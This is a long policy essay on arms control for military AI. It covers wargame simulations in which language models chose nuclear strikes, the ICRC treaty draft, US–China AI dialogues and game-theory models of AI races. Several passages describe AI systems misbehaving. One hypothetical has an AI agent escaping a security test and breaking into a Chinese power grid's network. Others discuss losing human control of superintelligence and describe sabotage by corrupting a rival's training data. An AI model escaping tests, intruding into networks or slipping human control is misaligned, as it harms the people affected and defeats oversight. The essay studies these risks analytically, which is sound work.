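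Simulations can show that a kind of failure is possible and which conditions make it more frequent, but these percentages do not estimate the chance of a real war. A model given "nuclear strike" as a permitted move may respond as if the exercise were fiction, and human players know that nobody will die. Researchers can also change the results by rewording the instructions. Still, even one unexplained nuclear attack in a thousand runs would be a good reason not to give a model control over nuclear weapons.

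The experiments with language models give only indirect support to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most of the models acted as national leaders or advisers, and the ICRC's proposal excludes decision-support systems, such as a model that advises a president. The RAND game is more relevant, because limits on area, time and the number of attacks would give commanders a better chance of stopping an accidental exchange between drones. But its evidence is the weakest of the five studies, because it comes from a single game.

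### Technical work for AI researchers

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, conclude more broadly from the simulations that if two countries sign an agreement but let AI models help with their military decisions, neither can be sure that its own model will respect the agreement, let alone its rival's. They argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research because diplomats cannot solve this problem by themselves.

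They suggest that researchers develop ways for rivals to inspect a military model's weights, training data or logs without exposing secrets. They also suggest testing whether the computing power behind a military model is a good guide to how dangerous it is. They expect a closer link than for general-purpose models, but nobody has shown one yet. If they are right, governments could limit computing power for military AI without restricting civilian AI. They also propose studying how rivals reach stable agreements and how to detect a gradual loss of human control before it becomes hard to reverse.

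The paper also presents arguments against its own position. Inspections can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and some critics think arms control cannot change the conflicting interests that lead to war. States never agreed on a formal verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because the same research serves both medicine and weapons. Limits on military AI may be even harder to verify, since software is easier to hide than a laboratory.

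Good technical tools may also not be enough. American and Russian experts knew how to count nuclear warheads, yet the New START treaty expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and discuss information exchanges as a first step. Their argument is therefore a stronger case for preparing for binding rules than for the seven states' timetable.

### Spread to armed groups

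*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, fears autonomous weapons could soon be widely accessible. Armed groups already use ordinary drones, and a group that obtained one copy of targeting software could install it on hundreds of them without training hundreds of pilots. Deen also describes drone attacks in Sudan's civil war that reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, over one weekend. Those drones may well have had human pilots, so the attacks show how far drones have spread but not what autonomy adds.

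The ICRC's draft addresses armed groups by forbidding anyone to transfer a prohibited weapon, directly or indirectly, and by binding every side in a civil war on the territory of a state that has joined. A rebel commander who used a drone that hunted people would be breaking the same rule as a government officer who did the same.

Few rebel groups would change their behaviour because of a treaty. It would also do little to stop a small group from combining a commercial drone with free image-recognition software, because no government could ban those without damaging farming, rescue work and much else. A treaty could probably do more to slow the spread of the advanced weapons that armed groups get from states, because the manufacturers and governments that supply them have something to lose by breaking the rules.

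### Common rules for weaker states

When Guterres and Spoljaric first called for a treaty in 2023, they said that clear red lines "will benefit all States", as quoted in UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. The benefit is clearest for countries that cannot win a race in military AI. A government with a small defence budget would have to buy autonomous weapons from a great power, build cheap ones, or go without while its neighbours armed. A common limit would let it spend less on weapons and worry less about its neighbours. A treaty would also give it a say in the rules, whereas it has no vote on a Pentagon directive. At a meeting in New York in September, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for "effective rules that preserve meaningful human control".

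Common rules also have commercial appeal. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that even arms manufacturers have asked for more clarity about the law. A company that has to satisfy many governments, each with its own interpretation of "human judgement", might prefer a single standard, even a fairly strict one.

On the other hand, cheap autonomous weapons might help weaker states more than strong ones. Ukraine has used cheap drones to hold off a much larger army. A small country facing invasion could reasonably think that a ban on the most useful versions would help the invader, especially if the invader had not joined the treaty. The two-tier design partly addresses this concern because it would still allow drones that attack tanks and armoured carriers. But it would forbid autonomous attacks on the infantry that an invader needs to take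 and hold ground.

This problem would be worse if the great powers stayed out. A treaty that binds Mexico and New Zealand but not Russia or the United States mainly restricts armies that were never likely to break its limits. Supporters hope such a treaty can still change the great powers' behaviour.

### What a weapons treaty would leave out

The most serious gap in the ICRC's proposed treaty is that it would not apply to AI targeting software if a person selects every target. Armies already commonly use AI this way. Suppose an army gives up its autonomous drone and buys such software instead. The software marks 400 vehicles a day as troop carriers, and an officer looks at the screen for 20 seconds before approving each strike. If one mark in 50 is wrong and the officer misses half of those errors, the army hits four wrong vehicles every day.

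Under the ICRC's rule about human input, a lawyer could argue that the software and the missiles together formed an autonomous weapon if the officer's approval had no real effect on which vehicles the army attacked. But proving that the approval had no real effect would require records that armies keep secret. The provision on human review of AI-identified targets would have dealt with the problem more directly, but the United States and Russia reportedly removed it from the September report.

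A partial treaty can still be worth having if it does not push armies towards something equally dangerous. The ICRC's draft treaty might do so, because an army could comply by adding a hurried human approval to a system that otherwise worked as before. To prevent that, negotiators would need to set a minimum standard for the approval, such as enough time and information for the officer to reject a target. The draft contains no such standard, although the ICRC has separately recommended safeguards for decision-support systems.

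## The case for limited commitments: narrow bans, voluntary norms and bilateral deals

A treaty that the United States, China and Russia refused to join would not bind the armies most able to start a large war using AI. Some specialists and officials therefore prefer smaller promises that these states might make, such as a ban on one narrow kind of weapon, voluntary principles, or a deal between two governments.

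In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described the United States and China as the only AI superpowers and urged their leaders to talk directly before anyone tried to build a global system. In 2021 Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had suggested more modest steps, known as confidence-building measures. One was an agreement on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023.

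### Why a smaller promise might do more

The main advantage of a bilateral deal is that negotiators can concentrate on what the two governments fear and drop whatever either cannot accept. It also needs fewer governments to agree. If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, there would be about a 28 per cent chance that all of them would accept it, compared with 98 per cent for two parties. The number of parties matters less than this calculation suggests, because governments don't decide independently and the trouble in Geneva came more from a few powerful states. A bilateral deal would still need the consent of two of those states.

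Washington and Beijing both fear an accident, and neither would gain from a war over Taiwan that began with a faulty drone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that talks on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Two leaders can also reach agreement faster than a large conference. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, asked their experts for elements of an instrument in 2023, and moved on to drafting the instrument itself only in November 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and by late September they had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They were quick partly because they left the difficult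 details for later.

Finally, a promise about who makes a decision does not require either government to admit inspectors or hand over software. This makes it much easier for armed forces to accept but also easy to break in secret, so the approach works best for promises that each side has its own reasons to keep. A leader who wants personal control of nuclear weapons, for example, gives up nothing by promising not to let a machine decide whether to use them. Critics can fairly reply that such a promise changes very little. Supporters hope it will at least give officials on both sides a shared rule to point to, and someone to call, before a crisis starts.

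### What China says it supports

China wants the UN to lead on AI, but the weapons ban it has proposed is very narrow. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports setting up an international AI body within the UN framework. China has also been building its own network. Asia Times (2026) reported that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

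China told the CCW in 2018 that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose banning their development. Its 2022 working paper divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones. The paper listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, and the radar-hunting munition in the example of the valley with two villages has only some of them.

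| Characteristic | What it means | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Only if it has no working abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation or target | No, because it looks for one kind of radar |
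| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No, if engineers froze its software before launch |

China called the list open-ended, but the usual reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify. To build one, engineers would have to remove a munition's abort command and target profile, then let it keep learning in flight. It might attack a radar, an ambulance or the soldiers who launched it. No sensible commander would want such a weapon, and the law of war already forbids it because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover any weapon whose effects users could not predict, even if it met none of China's other conditions.

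China considers a weapon acceptable only if it always stays under human control, can be suspended at any time, and complies with the law of war. These conditions are strict enough that a munition that relies on a radio link would fail them if jamming cut the link, because nobody could then suspend it. That failure alone would still leave it far from China's category of unacceptable weapons. Many existing weapons fall between the two categories, and China has not made clear what should happen to them.

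### China's words and its conduct

China repeated its general position at the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the Chinese diplomat Li Chijiang urged all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapons under human control. In the same official account, he promised that China would "advance military intelligentization" while staying out of an arms race. China then declined to sign the summit's voluntary declaration.

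Geopolitechs summarises the reasons for this refusal given by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily. According to Jin, China found terms like "responsible use" vague and suspected that the text would lock in the West's technological lead. Jin also wrote that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed to keep room to develop and deploy it. In Jin's view, both Beijing and Washington feared that a rival would break the rules unnoticed, and saw little value in a non-binding declaration. That last complaint is hard to reconcile with China's reluctance to endorse a binding protocol in Geneva.

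The gap between diplomacy and military policy was already visible in April 2018. The China specialist Elsa Kania pointed out at the time that the Chinese air force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day that Chinese diplomats called for a ban. The following year Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said Chinese companies were selling drones that they advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. The advertisements may have exaggerated, and Esper had an interest in making a rival look reckless, but even as advertised, the drones would not have met all five of China's criteria.

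On a charitable reading, China is behind the United States in AI and distrusts rules that American allies draft. On this reading, it prefers the UN because developing countries have votes there, and it sees a narrow ban as a realistic start that states could later widen. China has never voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and only Russia reportedly objected in the last hours of the Geneva talks in November.

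A sceptic would reply that a ban on weapons nobody wants lets China look cooperative while keeping all its drones. China also risks little by calling for UN leadership as long as it can count on the United States and Russia to obstruct the UN's work.

The sceptical reading fits the evidence on weapons better. It is hard to name a Chinese weapon that the proposed ban would remove, and Jin's explanation openly includes the wish for room to deploy military AI. But China may still be sincere about avoiding accidents, since it has made agreements on that subject with two very different American presidents.

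### The American declaration of 2023

The main American attempt at a limited commitment was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department launched it in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Endorsing governments agree to ten measures for their own armed forces, many of them similar to those in the Pentagon's directive.

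An army that endorsed the declaration and wanted to use the radar-hunting munition would have its lawyers review the weapon and senior officials oversee its development. Engineers would define its uses explicitly, test it throughout its life and document their methods so that defence staff could audit them. Operators would learn its limits and guard against automation bias. The army would also need safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a munition that behaved unexpectedly.

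These principles cover decision-support software as well as weapons, so they reach the targeting systems that the proposed Geneva protocol would leave out. But they are weaker than the protocol would be, because they ban no weapons, do not require governments to report what they have done, and provide no way to check compliance. The February version included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped this from the November text.

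By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia were not among them. Their absence seriously weakens a commitment meant to reach the states that matter, and it gives some support to Jin's charge that Washington prefers "small-circle" rules among its allies. The endorsing governments met near Washington in March 2024 to compare how they were applying the principles.

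The declaration has no expiry date, and allies can go on following it. But the Trump administration now votes against even non-binding UN texts on military AI and refused to sign the A Coruña text, so the declaration seems to have lost its main sponsor. A voluntary text can help officials who already want to follow it, but it gives them little help when a new government has other priorities.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

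Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the commitment.

The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but China had not. In the Lima statement, China made the same promise without a treaty or inspections. The statement was also specific enough that a president who let software launch a nuclear missile would clearly have broken it.

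Early-warning software that influences the decision is a harder problem. If it wrongly reported a nuclear attack and a president believed it and retaliated, a human would still have made the decision, so the promise would be kept. The two leaders did not say how much time or independent information a person needs to be in control.

In 2025, the United States opposed a UN General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear command, and China did not support it. Both countries seem more comfortable stating the principle themselves than having other countries ask for it. One reason may be that the resolution went further than their own statements and covered the integration of AI into nuclear command as a whole.

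### The September dialogue and the incident channel

Biden's officials held one round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments did not hold another until well into Trump's second term. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, a governance centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were more cautious about whether the new channels would achieve much. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the first AI dialogue under Trump.

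Trump and Xi arrived at their Washington summit on 24 September with different aims. Trump had just written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always be "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, create a channel for reporting incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

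*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November". "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to the term, though the Chinese announcement did not use it.

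The larger difficulty is the channel's purpose. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

An AI agent at an American company might escape from a security test and break into a Chinese power company's network. Engineers in China would see an attack from American servers and could not tell whether the US military had ordered it. An official in Washington could use the channel to explain the accident, list the affected machines and promise that the company was shutting the agent down. Beijing might then decide not to retaliate. But a government that had ordered a real attack could send the same message. The American official might also prefer to say nothing, because a warning would reveal that an American model could get into the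 network.

The United States and China do not always use the channels they have. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. An AI channel would be more reliable if the two governments agreed in advance what they had to report.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, made the same point in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It argued that the arrangement could not remain a verbal promise. It said the two sides had to agree on what counted as a "major risk", which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if one of them failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

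Bessent, whose agenda was slightly different, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping decisions subject to human judgement. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), likewise proposed discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. These subjects are useful, but a shared testing method for commercial models would not by itself limit any military use.

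American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described this as their first dialogue on the subject, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) accordingly called the November meeting the "next round".

By early December there was no clear public confirmation that the second round had taken place. On 24 November Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may have met there without announcing it.

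### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's three versions of it: humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

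These would be very different rules. If a president ordered an air campaign and autonomous drones then chose 1,000 targets in a day, the third version would be satisfied because a human had launched the operation. The first version would require a person to take part in all 1,000 decisions. The second would apply only to strikes that counted as "major" actions.

The word "major" also excludes the kind of accident that a limited deal ought to prevent. If a faulty patrol drone fired the first shot at a disputed border, nobody would call that a major military action, even if it started a battle.

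The Chinese account is even more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It mentions no agreement on military decisions.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
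| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI" dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military actions | Xi calls for human control of AI in general |

Bessent probably did not invent the understanding, since it fits what China has been saying for years and Chinese officials would have had little reason to reject it in conversation. But he had an interest in presenting the trip as a success, and Xinhua's silence makes it unlikely that the two leaders agreed on a common text. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, more than a week after the meeting, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima statement, but it is much less certain that both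 governments regard it as a commitment.

### Deals that depend on two leaders

Both the dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding came out of personal meetings, and either leader could abandon them without a vote or a notice period. They are also tied to the rest of the relationship: Bessent, who worked on the incident channel, also handles tariffs and investment, so a trade dispute could easily disrupt the AI talks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement, but in the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said American companies had to keep their lead.

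Taiwan is the greater danger to such channels. China cut off several military channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island in 2022. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing has tended to close channels when tensions rise, which is when a channel for handling incidents would matter most. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen and warned against "major disruptions" to relations.

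Frequent meetings may help the arrangement last. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and they expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. If officials use that plan to define incidents and reporting deadlines, the next president would inherit a working procedure, which would be much harder to ignore than a promise that exists mainly in a television interview.

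### The states left out

A deal between Washington and Beijing would include the two countries with the most advanced general-purpose models, so it is a reasonable format for addressing accidents with frontier AI, at least for now. It is much less suitable for autonomous weapons, because Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Türkiye and Iran all make military drones and would not be bound by it. Even perfect compliance by the United States and China would not change how the Russian and Ukrainian armies fight in Ukraine.

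China itself is ambivalent about the bilateral format. 玉渊谭天 called for AI governance to include more countries, since all of society would bear the consequences of unsafe models. It also reported California state senator Jerry McNerney's suggestion that his state could start building trust and common procedures with China while the federal government moved more slowly. California is home to many leading AI companies and might make progress on civilian safety, but it has no authority over the US armed forces.

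Countries near a possible conflict have the strongest reason to object to bilateral deals. If an American autonomous vessel collided with a Chinese one off the Philippines, Washington and Beijing could discuss it through their bilateral channel. The Philippine government would have no right to the same information, even though fighting might begin in its waters.

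## Whether restraint always loses in a race between rivals

A government can accept every argument for limiting military AI and still refuse to limit its own, saying that its rivals will build theirs regardless. If that is right, neither a treaty nor a deal between two leaders is likely to last. The claim is about incentives, so it helps to express them as numbers.

### A game in which building always pays

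Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build a more powerful military AI or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by restraining. B faces the same payoffs, so each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to restrain don't help, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

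*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows a state down, any state that pauses to do more of it becomes less secure, so states do too little. This follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both states. The paper puts capability first because it considers defeat by a rival an immediate danger and losing control of AI a later one.

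### What a shared danger changes

Now suppose that both states lose 1.5 whenever either of them builds. This represents the risk of an accident or a loss of control, such as a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state loses 15.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A builds | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If B restrains, A now does better to restrain too, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2.5. If B builds, A still does better to build. Both restraining and both building are therefore stable outcomes, since neither state can gain by changing course alone. This is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Dasdan points out that Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma in both forms in 1978.

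A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p − 0.5(1 − p) to A, and building is worth 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good as building only if p is two thirds or more. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent should therefore build, even if both it and its rival would much prefer mutual restraint.

The more a government fears the danger, the less it needs to trust its rival before choosing restraint. With a shared loss of 3 instead of 1.5, a one-in-three chance that the rival will restrain itself is enough. With a loss below 1, building is always the better choice, as in the original game. But both governments have to see the danger. If American officials put the loss at 1.5 and Chinese officials put it at 0.5, China will build regardless, and the Americans will build too if they know what the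 Chinese think.

Restraint can be the better choice even when a rival builds, if each additional project adds its own danger. Suppose the shared loss is 1.5 when one state builds and 3 when both do. A state whose rival is building then gets −0.5 by restraining and −1 by building too.

Which game two governments are playing depends on their beliefs about the danger and about each other. It can also depend on how the AI is used. Better guidance for cheap drones is close to the original prisoner's dilemma, since most of the harm falls on the enemy. Software that could wrongly report a nuclear attack, or a superintelligent system that nobody could control, would also endanger the state that built it.

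### Playing more than once

Restraint may also hold in the prisoner's dilemma because governments can respond to each other over time. Suppose the two states play it every year, and each restrains until the other builds, then builds for good. A state that cheats gets 4 that year and 2 every year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. If it values next year at least half as much as this year, it gains nothing by cheating.

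Mutual restraint works only if each state would notice cheating and punish it soon enough. It also fails if one state could win the race permanently with a single year of building, because the loser would have no later chance to respond. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on the belief that AI will speed up its own development.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a more realistic version in which two companies can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, racing at all times is no longer stable, and the companies can hold themselves to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is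 possible. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a similar result for two players who each always play safe or always play unsafe. Both patterns are stable when the maximum risk is between about 52 and 92 per cent.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that can hide its newest system gains a larger lead before its rival reacts, so in part of the middle range, restraint survives only if the rival's reaction is delayed briefly. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a state that fears conquest could lose more than profits.

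### How dangerous a race becomes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of how much risk competitors take once they are already racing. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works safely; otherwise, there is a disaster.

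A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when skill ranges from 0 to 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
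| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer but, surprisingly, knowing the teams' skill can make it more dangerous. If everyone knows everyone's skill and enmity is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead in skill takes a care level of only 0.3, because taking more would let the second team compete. Two teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, have no such reason to take less care.

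In this model, every team must build, and a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. The model is therefore useful for working out what makes a race more dangerous, but not whether two governments could agree not to race.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their two-state version, luck matters too, and a number called decisiveness sets how much. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 99 per cent if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

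They also found that openness is riskier than secrecy only in very decisive races. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. In their plotted example, openness becomes riskier at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65 per cent of the time.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that openness helps. The results differ because states in the older models choose their level of care only once, so information can only affect how recklessly they race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see a rival speed up and respond, which gives each a reason not to speed up first. Governments can respond too, so this model is the better guide to whether an agreement would last. But a government that learned its rival was only just behind might still be tempted to hurry.

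How hostile the rivals are also affects who takes the risks. In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing for safety. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if the racer wins, and they measure the cost of a disaster in multiples of the value of winning safely. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part, their formulas give these results:

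- Below about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival races.

If the loser kept 30 per cent of the winner's benefits, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the gap between the states is large, the leader may pause for fear of a disaster while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

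A "pause" in this model means slower, safer development. A pausing state still has about an 18 per cent chance of beating an equally capable rival that races, and it would then build a safe system. Most people would presumably say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good, so the model seems to imply that any government that believed in a 15 per cent risk should pause at once, whatever its rival did. But if pausing meant dropping out altogether, the rival would win and the 15 per cent risk would remain, so a state would always do better to race if its rival was racing. This undermines the argument for stopping alone, but not the argument for mutual restraint.

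*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models competition between companies and reaches a similar conclusion. In its illustrative example, three competing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power each may use for research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

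Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can lower the risk somewhat but doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from going faster.

The exact figures in all these models deserve little weight, since the researchers chose most of the inputs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, first values mutual restraint at 3 for each state, the same as racing alone. It then raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would also reduce the risk of war, which makes the game a trust dilemma. If someone doubts that reasoning and keeps the 3, a state gains nothing by choosing restraint even when its rival does. The more dependable result,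 which recurs across several quite different models, is that racing wins when the shared danger is small and restraint becomes possible when the danger is large enough.

### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

Some people who take the danger seriously still want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely for a healthy lead. He argued that this would let it "cash in" part of the lead for safety work at the critical moment and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

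Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to this without equations in their October paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see three dangers in a race. The United States could lose it. The race could also lead to war, because AI capabilities are hard to count and each side might think it was about to win or fall hopelessly behind. People could also lose control of AI altogether, since building it carelessly is faster than building it safely.

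Critics object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would then use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. The objection is strong when the race is close because, by Aschenbrenner's own reasoning, the leader can slow down only as far as its lead allows. The best Chinese models are only some months behind. A country with a lead of several years could be much more cautious.

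Rendall and colleagues favour research on AI safety rather than arguing that the United States should simply stop. They also favour one country doing such research alone and then sharing it, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods avoids the problem in the two-state game because a government can do it without trusting its rival to hold back. But better safety methods might also make a rival more confident about racing.

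### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project instead of trusting the rival to restrain itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival's project rather than let the rival gain total dominance through superintelligence or risk losing control of it.

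"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI projects. The state would begin by spying on the rival's AI developers. It could then secretly sabotage a project, for example by corrupting the training data so the finished model performs badly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

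Hendrycks and colleagues consider this standoff the default already, because data centres are so hard to protect. Those above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and still leave it open to damage by hackers or disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to missiles.

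The two-state game without a shared danger shows how the threat of sabotage could work. A state that builds alone gets a payoff of 4. If its rival can wreck the project with probability q, leaving the builder with 2 because its money was wasted, the expected payoff from building alone falls to 4 − 2q. This is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if the sabotage would succeed more than half the time.

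The rival must also be willing to act. In the game, being left behind lowers its payoff by 2, from 3 to 1. A secret cyberattack might lower its payoff by less than that, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country could lower it by vastly more. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a competitor with superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, so being left behind would also lower that state's payoff by far more than 2.

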